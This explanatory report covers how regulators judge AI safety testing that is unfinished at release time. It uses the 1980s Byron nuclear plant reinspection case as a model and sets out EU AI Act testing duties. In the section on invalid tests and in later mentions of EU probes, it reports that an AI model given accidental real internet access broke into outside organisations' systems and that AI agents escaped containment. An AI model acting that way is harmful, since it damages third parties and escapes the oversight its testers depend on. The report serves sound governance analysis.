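# Unfinished Safety Testing Before an AI Release: How Regulators Judge It and What They Accept Meanwhile

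## What a regulator has to decide when testing is unfinished

Before releasing an advanced AI model, companies test whether it could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, whether it might act against its operators' instructions, and whether its safeguards hold when users attack them. This testing takes weeks or months, and the planned release date can arrive before it is finished. The developer then asks the regulator to let it go ahead anyway. Sometimes the company's own staff already use the model every day. The regulator has to decide, without the results of the remaining tests, whether to refuse, wait, or allow something smaller than a full release, such as access for a short list of customers.

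An evaluation is a planned test of what a model can do, what it tends to do, or what a determined user can make it do. Red-teaming is testing in which people or programs try to make a model or its safeguards fail. A 200-question test ends when the model has answered every question. Red-teaming has no fixed endpoint like this and stops when the team runs out of time or ideas, so someone has to decide beforehand how much testing is enough.

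Quality assurance is an older engineering term for planned checks that give grounds for confidence that people did the work as required. Here it means checking the evaluation of the model, including whether the testers had the version that will ship, whether the logging worked, and whether anyone left out inconvenient runs without saying so.

### Four conditions that look alike

"Testing is still under way" can describe four quite different states of affairs, and the right answer to one is often useless for another.

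The mildest form of unfinished testing is a late report. A red team might finish on a Friday and need ten days to sort through 3,000 transcripts. The evidence exists, but nobody has written it up. Waiting does little harm, and the regulator can ask for the raw results in the meantime.

Sometimes a developer has not run a test at all. For example, it may plan to check whether its model can carry out a long cyberattack with software tools, but the practice network will not be ready until a month after launch. The regulator then has no evidence about that risk, and good scores in biology do not make up for that. It has to hold the release or have the developer switch off the ability in question (here, the tools and the network access) until the test has taken place, and in both cases it needs a date for the test.

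Some tests have been run but are invalid. In 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed that some of its cybersecurity evaluations had gone wrong. According to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*, a configuration error at Irregular, the company's testing partner, gave Claude real internet access when it should have been in a simulation, and the model got into the systems of three organisations. The result is invalid because the test did not take place under the planned conditions. The developer has to find the cause, run the test again, and recheck every other test that used the same set-up. The break-ins should still be kept as evidence about the model and its containment. Invalidity is usually harder to see than this. If the testers did a poor job of elicitation, which means drawing out a model's full abilities, the score is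 too low but the test is still marked as complete.

Finally, a testing programme can be complete but inconclusive. Suppose forty volunteers plan a laboratory procedure, half of them with the model's help. The helped group does slightly better, but the margin of error includes both no benefit and a benefit above the developer's own limit. All the planned tests are done, so waiting won't resolve the uncertainty. The regulator needs a larger or different test, a more modest safety claim from the developer, or restrictions that assume the benefit exceeds the limit.

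The distinction matters because extra time solves only some of these problems. A thirty-day extension is enough for a late report and may be enough to run a missing test. It doesn't help if a test is invalid and nobody has noticed, or if a test was inconclusive and nobody designs a better one.

### The plan, the work and the results

The regulator ultimately has to decide whether the whole testing programme, as designed and carried out, supports the safety claim the developer bases on it. This requires separate judgements about the plan, the work so far and the results.

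A regulator can judge the test plan before the first test runs, by checking whether the tests cover the ways this model could do harm and whether the developer fixed the pass mark in advance. It can judge the quality of the work at any point, on whatever part is done, by looking at who did the testing, on which version of the model, and with what records. Early passes cannot establish a safety claim, so the regulator has to wait for the full results before accepting one, though a single clear failure can be enough to reject it sooner. A regulator that forms no view until testing is complete is therefore putting off two judgements it could make now, and may be waiting for a bad plan to finish when the results will not help.

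American nuclear regulators have long made the same distinctions. Fitzgerald (1985), in *Review of ALAB-793 (In the Matter of Commonwealth Edison Company)*, sent the members of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) an appeal board's decision on the Byron plant in Illinois. A licensing board had refused a licence while a reinspection was still unreported, and the appeal board had asked whether the reinspection programme, "as formulated and executed", gave the necessary confidence. Young (1983), in *NRC Staff Proposed Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law*, cites an earlier appeal board ruling, from 1973, on the Midland plant in Michigan. That board held that a quality programme can satisfy every rule on paper and still be essentially worthless unless the company carries it out promptly, continuously and properly. It therefore wanted evidence about the managers' attitude as well as their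 technical skill.

US nuclear licensing requires "reasonable assurance" of safety, which falls short of certainty. Before it could authorise the Byron licence, the licensing board had to find that the company had carried out a quality assurance programme giving reasonable assurance that the plant could run without endangering the public. The company bore the burden of proof. But Young also quotes the rulings on Indian Point, a plant in New York, which held that no such programme can guarantee freedom from error and that an open deficiency does not automatically bar a licence. The decision depends on how significant the deficiency is and whether the regulator can still make the findings the law requires.

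That standard is sensible but loose. In August 1983 Young, counsel for the NRC's staff, argued that the record showed a company qualified and committed to run Byron safely. Five months later the licensing board refused the licence over quality assurance.

### Why nuclear construction is a useful source

By the time the regulator decides whether a nuclear plant may operate, its inspectors can no longer see much of the work, because concrete covers the steel and walls enclose the pipes and cables. They could not check it all even if they could see it. The appeal board in the Byron case remarked that the NRC's own inspection team could not have reviewed all the safety-related work at reasonable expense. The regulator therefore relies on inspectors employed by the builder's contractors, and on the records those inspectors keep. To decide whether the welds are sound, for example, it has to decide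 whether the people who inspected them were competent.

An AI regulator is in much the same position. It receives a report on thousands of test runs that it did not watch and has no time to repeat. A developer can rerun a test on a stored copy of the model, which is far easier than breaking open a wall. But unlike an unlicensed reactor, which sits idle, an unreleased model may already be in use writing its developer's code.

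The core of the nuclear approach is the eighteen criteria in Appendix B to Part 50 of Title 10 of the US Code of Federal Regulations. They came out of a decision about unfinished work. *Improving Quality and the Assurance of Quality in the Design and Construction* (Altman, Ankrum and Brach, 1984) reports that in 1968 the board hearing the licence case for the Zion plant halted the proceedings until the company presented a quality assurance programme and the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, wrote criteria to judge it by. The criteria took effect in June 1970.

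They still apply, with amendments as recent as March 2026. The current text, which CustomsMobile's *Appendix B to Part 50* reproduces, defines quality assurance as the planned and systematic actions needed for "adequate confidence" that a structure, system or component will perform satisfactorily in service. Several of the criteria carry over to AI testing with hardly a word changed:

- The people who check quality need enough authority to raise problems, and enough independence from cost and schedule where these conflict with safety. The company may delegate the work to contractors but keeps the responsibility.
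- Tests follow written procedures with acceptance limits. Someone has to make sure that the prerequisites are in place, that the instruments are adequate and that the conditions are suitable. (The Claude tests with live internet access would have failed on this one.)
- Inspectors may not inspect their own work. Where inspecting the product is impossible, the company monitors the methods, equipment and people instead.
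- Where the plan calls for a hold point, work may not pass that stage until a named representative consents.
- Tags or other markings show which items have passed their tests, so that nobody skips one by accident. The records identify who inspected, what they saw and whether it was acceptable.

None of this binds an AI developer. It is a tested list of what to ask.

It did not prevent serious failures, though. In the early 1980s, after trouble at five projects (Marble Hill, Midland, Zimmer, South Texas and Diablo Canyon), Congress ordered the NRC to find out what had gone wrong. For the resulting 1984 study, NUREG-1055 (by Altman and colleagues), NRC staff and contractors compared six construction projects, some with major quality problems and some without, and tried out independent audits at four sites.

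Altman and colleagues distinguished plants whose builders had put parts together wrongly from plants whose owners could not demonstrate whether the plant was right or wrong. Some plants had both problems. Similarly, an AI model may be dangerous, or it may be harmless but its developer unable to show it. The regulator cannot tell these cases apart when it decides, so it has to treat them alike. The remedies still differ, because the developer must change a dangerous model but produce evidence that a harmless one is safe.

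They concluded that the root cause was poor management. Poor craftsmanship contributed at some sites, but it resulted from badly run projects. Some owners had left oversight to their contractors, and others had let the quality assurance department become responsible for achieving quality when its job was to check it. Bad news was toned down as it passed up through the layers of management, and everyone was under pressure to control costs and stay on schedule.

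The study was equally critical of the NRC. Its staff had assumed that all companies were about equally competent. They were slow to see that scattered findings pointed to one failing project, and they spent too much effort on paperwork and too little on the work itself. They also set a higher threshold for acting on construction faults than on operating ones, partly because an unfinished plant did not yet endanger anyone and partly because they expected start-up testing to catch any faults. An AI regulator could easily make that last mistake by accepting doubtful early tests because it expects later tests, or monitoring after release, to find any problems.

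Altman and colleagues did not try to measure how quality assurance relates to safety, or how far the faults at the five plants had made them dangerous. Their study supports claims about why testing and inspection regimes break down, but not about how much risk a given gap adds. The NRC could always protect the public by denying an operating licence, but they thought that leaving the licensing decision open until a plant is complete serves nobody well. They wanted weak applicants screened out at the start and faults found while there was still time to correct them.

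### Who judges AI testing, and who can say no

The NRC can keep a plant shut. Few of the bodies that now look at AI testing have anything like that power.

The European Commission comes closest, through its AI Office. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) sets out the powers the office gained on 2 August 2026 over general-purpose models, the broad category that includes chatbots. The office can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and require a developer to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. Fines run up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph also describes the unit that oversees the riskiest models as small. The office can intervene, but developers do not need a licence from it before releasing a model. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute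 how far the law applies in the case of AI agents that hacked other firms. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, the Commission plans to open formal proceedings against both companies in December 2026 or January 2027. So far it has only sent requests for information, and it was still assessing the replies as of 6 December, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

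The US government relies mostly on developers' voluntary cooperation. Executive Order 14409 (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026) invites developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The order expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance. The main civilian testing body, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, recently renamed CAISSI), also needs developers' consent to test their models. It had completed more than 40 assessments by mid-2026, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews*, some of them on versions with reduced safeguards so that testers could look for the worst the models could do. In June, however, the administration stopped it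 from publishing its assessments, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. An Associated Press story in América TeVé, *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*, reports that the center has a budget of $10 million a year and no permanent head.

The same department has shown that it can also stop a model through export control. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that on 12 June 2026 the department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic shut both models off for every customer to be sure of complying, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Rozenshtein thought the legal basis plausible. But export control is a poor fit for unfinished testing, because it restricts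 who may receive a technology and does not depend on whether its maker has finished checking it.

Britain's AI Security Institute also tests models before release, but only when developers choose to give it access, and it cannot forbid anything. Reuters' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models* relays a Telegraph story that the US government had asked American developers not to share unreleased models with the institute, and dropped the request only in October.

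A firmer proposal from members of Congress, the American AI Security Act, would require developers to submit covered models to the National Security Agency for a 30-day review, extendable by another 30 days, and generally to carry out the agency's recommendations before release (MeriTalk, *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*). If the government missed its deadline, however, the developer could release the model. A separate proposal for mandatory CAISI evaluation would also allow release after a missed deadline, and the evaluator could not block a release even if it finished on time. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that such a requirement is only as effective as CAISI's capacity allows. Both proposals therefore set a default in the developer's favour when government testing is unfinished. Nuclear licensing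 has the opposite default, since a plant without a licence stays shut however long the review takes.

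## A worked case: the unfinished reinspection at the Byron nuclear plant

The two-reactor Byron plant is about seventeen miles southwest of Rockford, Illinois. Commonwealth Edison, the utility that owned it, began construction in 1976 and had finished a large part of it by early 1982. A dispute over inspectors then held up the plant's licence, because nobody could show that the people who had approved its wiring and piping had been qualified to do so.

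In NRC licensing cases of that period, a board of three administrative judges decided the issues in dispute, and an appeal board could review the result. The NRC's technical staff reviewed the plant but also appeared before the judges as a party, with its own lawyers and witnesses. The Rockford League of Women Voters and two other local groups, known as the intervenors, opposed the licence. Each side sent the judges a draft of the decision it wanted, and the judges drew heavily on these drafts. In its second Byron decision, printed in the October volume of NRC rulings (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 1984), the licensing board says that it often accepted agreed findings exactly as the parties presented them. Some of the wording in the rulings is therefore the utility's own, though the other parties could contest it first.

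### The doubt about the inspectors

In the spring of 1982 an NRC team examined the files meant to show that each contractor's inspectors had the right training and experience. ALAB-770, a May 1984 appeal ruling (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 1984), lists the faults. At Hatfield Electric, the electrical contractor, the team reviewed nine inspectors' qualifications. Three files had no evaluation sheet, one had no record of examinations or work samples, and two did not fully justify the inspector's level of certification. At Hunter Corporation, which installed the piping, two of seven files did not establish that the inspector had equivalent experience. Eight companies had faults of this kind. The NRC had already cited the utility in August 1978 because Hatfield lacked an approved procedure for meeting the national standard on inspectors' qualifications.

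The team found no serious construction defects. This was only mildly reassuring, because the team had checked a fraction of the work and everyone relied on the inspectors with disorganized files for the rest.

Commonwealth Edison recertified the inspectors who still worked at the site, under stricter procedures that took effect on 30 September 1982. Hatfield employed 46 inspectors at the time, all of whom needed more training, testing or paperwork. Recertification covered future inspections but not six years of past ones, many of them done by people who had since left. To check the past inspections, the utility proposed to have qualified inspectors reinspect a sample of the work that the original inspectors had passed, and to judge the original inspectors by how often the reinspectors agreed with them.

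### The rule for reinspection

The utility designed the programme with a good deal of input from the NRC's regional staff, and the physical reinspection began in March 1983.

1. The utility listed each contractor's inspectors in order of certification and took every fifth name. William Forney, the NRC's resident inspector at Byron, added the first name on each list and two to four others, choosing people whose certification looked weak.
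2. Reinspectors rechecked the work from each sampled inspector's first 90 days, as long as they could reach it, repeat the original check and trace it to that inspector. If they needed scaffolding, or had to strip off paint, insulation or fireproofing, the work still counted as reachable.
3. On objective items, such as dimensions and materials, an inspector passed if the reinspector agreed with at least 95% of the original decisions. On subjective items the pass mark was 90%. The only subjective item was the visual examination of welds.
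4. An inspector who failed on either kind of item had the next 90 days of that work rechecked. After a second failure the reinspectors went through all the inspector's remaining work of that kind, and the utility enlarged the sample of inspectors in that area by as much as 50%.
5. If an inspector failed the first 90 days and had no later work to recheck, the utility classed the inspector as indeterminate, kept the results in the data, and rechecked the next person on the list instead.

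The sample included 27% of Hatfield's inspectors, 26% of Hunter's, and 27% of those at Pittsburgh Testing Laboratory, an independent firm the utility had hired to test other contractors' work. An inspector needed at least 50 recheckable inspections to enter the sample, or 25 at Pittsburgh. The utility included every inspector from two other contractors, whose old certification procedures had caused particular concern.

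The utility and the NRC staff chose the first 90 days because poor training would do the most harm then, before experience on the job had made up for it.

### Refusal on a preliminary report

The licensing board held its first hearings on quality assurance in March and April 1983 and overlooked the finding about the inspectors' files. It took the matter up in August, after the intervenors had persuaded it to reopen the record, while the reinspection was still going on. The NRC's witnesses could not assure the board that the programme would achieve its purpose. They would not let the plant run until they were satisfied with the results, and they asked the board to leave that judgement to them. They hoped to finish assessing the results by the end of the year, but at the end of December the staff and the board had only a preliminary report.

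On 13 January 1984, the board refused the licence in decision LBP-84-2. The utility lost on quality assurance but won the other seven issues in dispute, as the intervenors later acknowledged in their *Proposed Supplemental Initial Decision*.

The board had too little assurance that the inspectors were competent, though it had not found them incompetent. About half of Hatfield's inspectors had needed more on-the-job training, and about half had needed retesting. The sample had left out some of the inspectors under suspicion. The board did not know whether the reasoning behind the sample was reliable, and the NRC's own witnesses could not help it find out.

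It also turned down the staff's offer to finish the assessment after the hearing. The intervenors were entitled to challenge the evidence and have judges settle the question, and they had won on the evidence so far.

The board found that Systems Control Corporation, which supplied supports and housings for electrical equipment, had run a fraudulent quality assurance programme. This was the worst record of any contractor, but the board did not see it as a reason to refuse a licence, because it believed that inspectors would recheck everything the company had supplied. It was willing to let the NRC staff evaluate the results. A complete recheck makes the first inspector's competence irrelevant. If only a sample is rechecked, someone still has to decide how well it represents the rest, and the board thought this should be decided at the hearing.

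The board had considered telling the parties what troubled it, keeping the case and waiting for the reinspection to finish. It refused the licence at once instead because it thought this was less harsh on the utility, which could appeal immediately against a final decision but not against a postponement. The refusal was "without prejudice", so the utility could still seek a licence later. The utility appealed ten days afterwards (Miller, 1984, *Notice of Appeal*). The final report on the reinspection came out in February.

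### Withholding approval and denying it

The appeal board ruled on 7 May 1984, in ALAB-770. The utility had asked it to authorise the licence or, failing that, to order a new hearing. The intervenors wanted the refusal upheld. The NRC staff argued that the refusal was a mistake but that the record still didn't contain enough evidence to justify a licence, and the appeal board reached a similar conclusion.

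The utility mainly argued that nobody had found an uncorrected defect that mattered to safety, and that its quality assurance had not broken down widely. It relied on an earlier ruling about Callaway, a plant in Missouri. The appeal board disagreed, reasoning that the absence of reported defects proved little if the inspectors might have been incompetent, and that the licensing board had been obliged to withhold the licence as long as that doubt remained.

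But the appeal board held that an obligation to withhold a licence was not grounds for denying it. To deny it outright, the licensing board also had to find, based on evidence, that the failings could not be cured, or could not be overcome far enough to allow an informed judgement of whether the plant was properly built. The licensing board had made no such finding. It had expressly declined to call the utility institutionally incapable of running a proper quality assurance programme or unwilling to run one, and had noted that the utility was catching up. The final report was about to arrive and might settle the question in dispute, so the licensing board should have waited for it.

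The appeal board rejected the argument that waiting would have deprived the utility of an appeal. Parties generally have to wait for a final decision before they can appeal, however much an interim order hurts them. The utility could have asked for discretionary review, though it probably would not have got it.

The licensing board gave the sample as one of its reasons for refusing the licence. According to a footnote in ALAB-770, the utility complained that the judges had shown no interest in the sample's size at the August hearing, and its lawyer said that it could have answered the concern had it known. If the board had withheld the licence and explained why, instead of refusing it early, the utility would have had the chance to answer without an appeal.

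The appeal board agreed with the licensing board that the staff should not take over the assessment. NRC practice allowed the staff to resolve matters after a hearing only sparingly and in clear cases, such as minor procedural deficiencies. But the success of the reinspection was central to whether the plant could be licensed.

The appeal board therefore sent the case back for a new hearing, with a list of questions that the licensing board had to answer at minimum:

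- Was the programme sound even though Hatfield and Hunter employees had done the reinspecting, and in some cases knew whose work they were checking?
- Had the deficiencies gone into the statistics whatever form the reinspector had used to record them?
- Did the sample give enough confidence in the inspectors left out of it, and in the two contractors' work as a whole?
- Were the inspectors certified between September 1982, when the sample stopped, and early 1983, when recertification was complete, capable of doing the job?
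- Had the utility properly resolved every fault the programme turned up, such as poor welding?

It added Systems Control to the list because the assumption behind January's relaxed treatment of that company appeared to be wrong. In March the utility's lawyers had reported deficient welds on some of Systems Control's cable supports. The plan had called for reinspecting all the instrument panels already at Byron, but perhaps not the company's other equipment. When the licensing board handed the matter to the NRC staff, it was relying on a complete recheck that may never have taken place.

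The utility wanted different judges for the new hearing. The appeal board kept the original judges, who knew the record, and kept the appeal open so that nobody would have to file a new one. Chilk (1984), in *ALAB-770*, told the parties that the NRC's five commissioners had voted unanimously not to review the ruling, which became final on 10 August. By then the new hearing was well under way.

### What the reinspection found

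Every sampled inspector at Hatfield, Hunter and Pittsburgh passed the 95% mark on objective items for their first 90 days of work. On welds, one inspector at Hatfield, one at Hunter and three at Pittsburgh missed the 90% mark. Four of the five had no later work to recheck, so they were replaced in the sample by substitutes, who all passed. The fifth, at Pittsburgh, failed the second 90 days as well. According to the appeal board's December decision, reinspectors then checked the rest of that inspector's accessible work and extended the sample to every Pittsburgh inspector who had done accessible weld examinations. Those other inspectors all passed.

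The utility had set up the programme to test inspectors, but the data also contained a great deal about the plant itself. Sargent & Lundy, the firm that had designed Byron, went through the faults to see whether any of them mattered. The licensing board gave the totals in an overview attached to its October decision:

| | Hatfield (electrical) | Hunter (piping) |
|---|---|---|
| Items reinspected | 87,783 | 73,349 |
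| Discrepancies first recorded | 3,661 | 793 |
| Within design limits after all | 1,251 | 639 |
| Minor, accepted on engineering judgement | 2,010 | 75 |
| Analysed by calculation | 400 | 79 |
| Significant for the design | 0 | 0 |

The board at first doubted that more than 160,000 reinspections could have found nothing significant. The explanation it accepted was largely that the plant was stronger than it needed to be, so a weld could fall short of its specification and still be strong enough. Engineers design connections in groups and make every connection in a group strong enough for the heaviest load on any of them. Building codes add a further margin, and a structure built to code might carry twice its design load. Bolts and hangers come in fixed sizes, and builders often fit the next size up.

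The intervenors objected that Sargent & Lundy was judging faults in its own project without setting its criteria in advance. Charles Stokes, an engineer who testified for them, had reviewed many of the evaluations, but under cross-examination he could describe only one relevant example of a lack of objectivity, an inconsistency between two of the firm's engineering groups. Those groups had been examining different components under different codes. The appeal board found no sign that the firm's history with the plant had influenced its judgements, but the doubt would not have arisen if someone else had done the evaluations.

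### Checking the people who did the checking

The reinspection had begun because of doubts about inspectors, so the reinspectors needed checking too. They worked for the same contractors as the people they were assessing, but the contractors made sure that nobody reinspected their own work, and all the reinspectors had passed the stricter certification.

Dev Kochhar, a human factors specialist at the University of Michigan who testified for the intervenors, thought that the reinspectors might go easy on colleagues or be influenced by the previous inspector's findings. They usually knew whose work they were checking, and because the programme covered only accepted items, they also knew that the original inspector had accepted it. The licensing board agreed that complete independence would have been ideal but thought it impractical. It also found little opportunity for favouritism. Only five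 of Hatfield's original inspectors still worked there, and one of them was in the sample. Hunter identified the original inspectors to its reinspectors by number instead of name, and Pittsburgh brought in people from other sites. Still, the board said it had never understood why the reinspectors needed to know who the original inspector was.

It took more comfort from how strict the reinspectors had been with welds. Senior inspectors from outside the contractors reviewed every weld that the reinspectors had rejected, and accepted 1,150 of 3,136 at Hatfield, 12 of 121 at Hunter and 94 of 999 at Pittsburgh. This is good evidence that the reinspectors did not hesitate to find fault. But because the review covered only rejected welds, it could not reveal a bad weld that both the original inspector and the reinspector had passed.

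Two smaller checks tested the reinspectors' work. Kavin Ward, the NRC region's welding expert, examined 330 of the more than 31,000 reinspected welds, about 1%, and found no case in which a reinspector had missed a deficiency. Pittsburgh inspectors also repeated a random selection of the Hatfield and Hunter reinspections and got matching results at a very high rate. The intervenors objected that Pittsburgh was poorly suited to check other firms' work because its own inspectors had averaged only 85.3% on welds. The board replied that the five people who repeated the reinspections had all met the new certification standard.

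The utility also audited the programme and found lapses. Hatfield and Hunter had recorded some faults on informal "field problem sheets" when their procedures called for formal reports. Follow-up checks found that the faults Hatfield recorded this way were still counted in the statistics and that Hunter had also issued the formal reports. Pittsburgh had changed the status of some rejected welds without going back to the outside reviewer who had agreed with the rejection, and it had to resubmit the changed reports. None of this altered the outcome, but such lapses can make a programme's results look better than they were.

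### Objections to the sample

The sample was not a probability sample, in which every member of the population has a known chance of selection. Eugene Ericksen, a statistician who testified for the intervenors, argued that without a probability sample, the engineers must justify each assumption they use to generalize from the sample to the other inspectors. Martin Frankel, the utility's own statistician, agreed that this was not a probability sample, mainly because Forney had added names by hand. But he thought people with the right technical knowledge could still draw conclusions about the other inspectors.

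Forney added inspectors to make the test harder, but the intervenors produced figures suggesting that he had made it easier. In one set of Hunter weld inspections, the inspectors the NRC had added had a discrepancy rate of 1.5% (9 out of 594), against 3.3% (103 out of 3,134) for the others. The board answered that Forney had acted sensibly and that the argument would hurt the intervenors' own case, because if bad files did not predict bad inspecting, the files may never have been a reason for concern. That was a fair reply, but it did not address the statistical problem that adding hand-picked inspectors could lower the overall discrepancy rate. The simplest remedy would have been to report the every-fifth-name group separately.

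The drafts of this passage show how far the parties influenced the ruling. The utility's version dismissed Ericksen's objection as a "ritualistic" use of statistical theory. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *NRC Staff's Proposed Supplemental Initial Decision* (1984), a party's filing and not a ruling, cut that phrase and just declined to reject the engineers' conclusions. The board called Ericksen's approach "unrealistic" and accepted the sample.

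About 20% of Hatfield's inspections and 30% of Hunter's could not be repeated. Nor could well over half of Pittsburgh's, since the firm had mostly tested soil and concrete. The utility's draft had put the repeatable share at Pittsburgh at "somewhat" less than 50%, but the staff changed this to "appreciably", and the board kept the change. The reinspection also did not include two of Hatfield's eleven types of inspection or five of Hunter's forty-eight. The utility's witness had misstated which items his programme covered, and corrected himself only after the intervenors pointed out the errors.

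These gaps were tolerable for judging inspectors, because someone who examines accessible welds competently probably examines hidden ones competently too. They weakened any direct conclusion about the plant more, because nobody had reinspected the missing part. For that conclusion, the board relied on the general similarity between the work that reinspectors had seen and the work they had not, and on the sample's coverage of nearly the whole construction period.

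### The first 90 days, and what agreement proves

Kochhar also objected to sampling only the inspectors' first 90 days. He said new inspectors are most attentive just after training and then get bored, so that period would make their work look better than it was overall. He thought the utility should have sampled their whole time at Byron.

The board answered that the programme was testing whether inspectors had been properly trained, and that the early months were the right ones for this, as Kochhar agreed under questioning. It also answered that his theory had little evidence behind it. His experiments had lasted no more than two or three hours, his experience was mainly with assembly-line work such as tyre inspection, and he knew of no study of this effect that had run for more than a few days. He thought the decline would probably begin after a couple of days, in which case the first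 90 days would already include it.

The first answer is convincing only on the question of training. An inspector who was properly trained in 1977 might still have been careless in 1980, and the board accepted that this would matter to anyone using the data to judge the plant. But the board dismissed the possibility as speculative, even though it had no reinspection of later work to show that performance had held up.

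A more basic objection came from inside the NRC. Forney, whose team had found the bad files, told the licensing board at the new hearing that the small number of missed defects was as likely to be due to good construction and a generously designed plant as to good inspectors. D. W. Hayes, who headed the regional section that covered Byron, had written in an internal memorandum in February 1984 that the reinspection showed little about the inspectors' ability, and that the NRC should not argue otherwise. The staff's filing sets out both views and the two men's testimony. Hayes said he had meant only that the programme was not conclusive, and that he had written the memorandum to stimulate thinking. Forney called his disagreement with his colleagues "miniscule" and accepted that their conclusion was reasonable, though he would not draw it himself.

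Their point still holds despite these concessions. When nearly all the work is good, an inspector who approved everything without looking would agree with the reinspector nearly all the time. The intervenors had touched on this when they complained that a utility witness, John Hansel, had confused the rate at which inspectors agree with the rate at which they catch defects. The board did not resolve that dispute because the intervenors had accepted the 90% pass mark. It did concede in its overview that the absence of significant defects was limited evidence of competence, because larger safety margins left inspectors fewer such defects to find.

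Forney's alternative explanation, that the good results came from the builders, was compatible with granting the licence, since everyone wanted a well-built plant. But it affects how much we can trust the work that nobody rechecked. If the inspectors were good, their approval is a reason to trust the work hidden behind the walls, but if the good results came from the builders, one has to assume that they built the hidden parts equally well.

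### Refusing, waiting and approving

On 16 October 1984, in LBP-84-41, the licensing board set aside its January refusal and authorised licences for both reactors, subject to the remaining findings of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). It concluded that the inspectors had been competent and that Hatfield's and Hunter's work was adequate. Approval still came in stages. According to the transcript of a later NRC meeting, the NRC issued a licence on 31 October to load fuel and run at up to 5% of full power, and the commissioners then met separately to decide on full power for the first reactor.

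The intervenors appealed. Their main complaint was now that the programme had never directly shown that the inspectors had missed nothing important; they no longer argued much about whether the inspectors were competent. The appeal board rejected this complaint on 20 December, in ALAB-793. It said the doubt about Byron had come from poor certification records, not from the discovery of a dangerous defect that inspectors had overlooked. In the board's view, evidence that the inspectors were competent removed that doubt, and the quality of the work could then be presumed. The board therefore matched the proof it required to the reason for the doubt. If the 1982 team had found a serious defect that an inspector had passed, the same reinspection would presumably not have been enough.

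Under these rulings, refusal is the hardest of the three courses to justify. A regulator can withhold approval because of real uncertainty about something essential, even when nobody has found anything wrong with the plant. To refuse outright, it also needs reason to think that further work cannot remove the uncertainty. A regulator that waits should say what troubles it and examine the results properly when they arrive. At Byron, waiting was also safe because the reactors were idle.

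The licensing board did not require all the work to be finished before approval. When the new hearing ended in August 1984, inspectors were still checking one type of Systems Control equipment, and the board left the outcome to the NRC staff. In January, it had left all of the company's work to the staff because it was mistaken about how much was being rechecked. This time, the board had evidence that the rest of the equipment was safe. The remaining programme could extend to every item, the staff had found the programme's design adequate, and none of the parties objected.

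## Establish what the law requires to be finished before release

The Byron reactors had to stay shut until the utility held a licence, but a company generally needs no permission to release an AI model in Europe or the United States. The company has legal duties, and it decides for itself when it has done enough to release the model. A regulator who hears that testing is unfinished therefore has to work out whether the law required the developer to finish it before release. If it didn't, a demand to wait may have no legal basis.

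### The AI Act and the code of practice

The EU's AI Act reserves its strictest duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". These are models at least as capable as the most advanced ones, and the Act presumes that they include any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, Article 55 requires developers of these models to evaluate them with standardised protocols and state-of-the-art tools, which includes carrying out and documenting adversarial testing (red-teaming). Developers must also assess and reduce the risks that may come from developing, releasing or using the model, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its computers against theft and misuse.

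These duties are binding, but Article 55 sets no pass mark and no deadline for finishing tests. The Commission could not prove a breach just by showing that one planned test was unfinished on release day. It would have to argue that without this test the developer had not really assessed the risk. That would be easy if a company sold a model for security work without testing its hacking ability, but hard if the developer had already run four tests like the missing one.

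The details are in a voluntary code of practice that independent experts drafted for the Commission in 2025. Bertuzzi notes in *EU rules on AI models become enforceable* (2026) that most leading Western developers have signed it but Meta has not. A developer that hasn't signed has the same Article 55 duties and must convince the Commission by other means that it meets them. A signatory that breaks the code does not automatically break the Act, but it loses its easiest way of showing that it complies.

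The AI Office promised that for the first year it would treat signatories as acting in good faith even if they had not yet put every commitment into practice. That leniency ended on 2 August 2026. Models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

### What signatories have to finish

Most of the code's deadlines depend on "placing on the market", which is when a developer first makes a model available in the EU, whether through an app, a download or a paid connection to its servers. The code requires a full risk assessment before then (Measure 1.2, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*). The developer identifies the risks, analyses each one and decides whether it is acceptable. If it is not, the developer adds safeguards and repeats the assessment.

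Every assessment has to cover four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. As part of the analysis, the code requires state-of-the-art evaluations for each risk, including open-ended tests for unexpected behaviour. Lighter automated tests are enough at checkpoints during training, but they do not replace the full assessment. The developer may reuse earlier work that still applies to the model. If the developer later changes the model in a way that undermines its case for safety, it has to repeat the assessment before customers get the changed version.

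Under Measure 4.2, a signatory may go ahead only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. A signatory that releases a model while a necessary evaluation is still running breaks this commitment, whatever the result. Any dispute will probably be about which evaluations were necessary, because the code leaves the choice of tests largely to the developer. The developer can describe the unfinished tests as extra research that its decision didn't depend on.

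Each signatory writes a safety framework that describes how it assesses risk and what risk it will accept. It must confirm the framework at least two weeks before release and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming it. This lets the office see before release what kind of evidence the developer plans to rely on.

### Three weeks for the report

The developer reports the results of its assessment in a Model Report, which the AI Office normally receives by the time the model reaches the market. Measure 7.7 allows a delay of up to 15 business days if the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith and the developer sends an interim report without delay.

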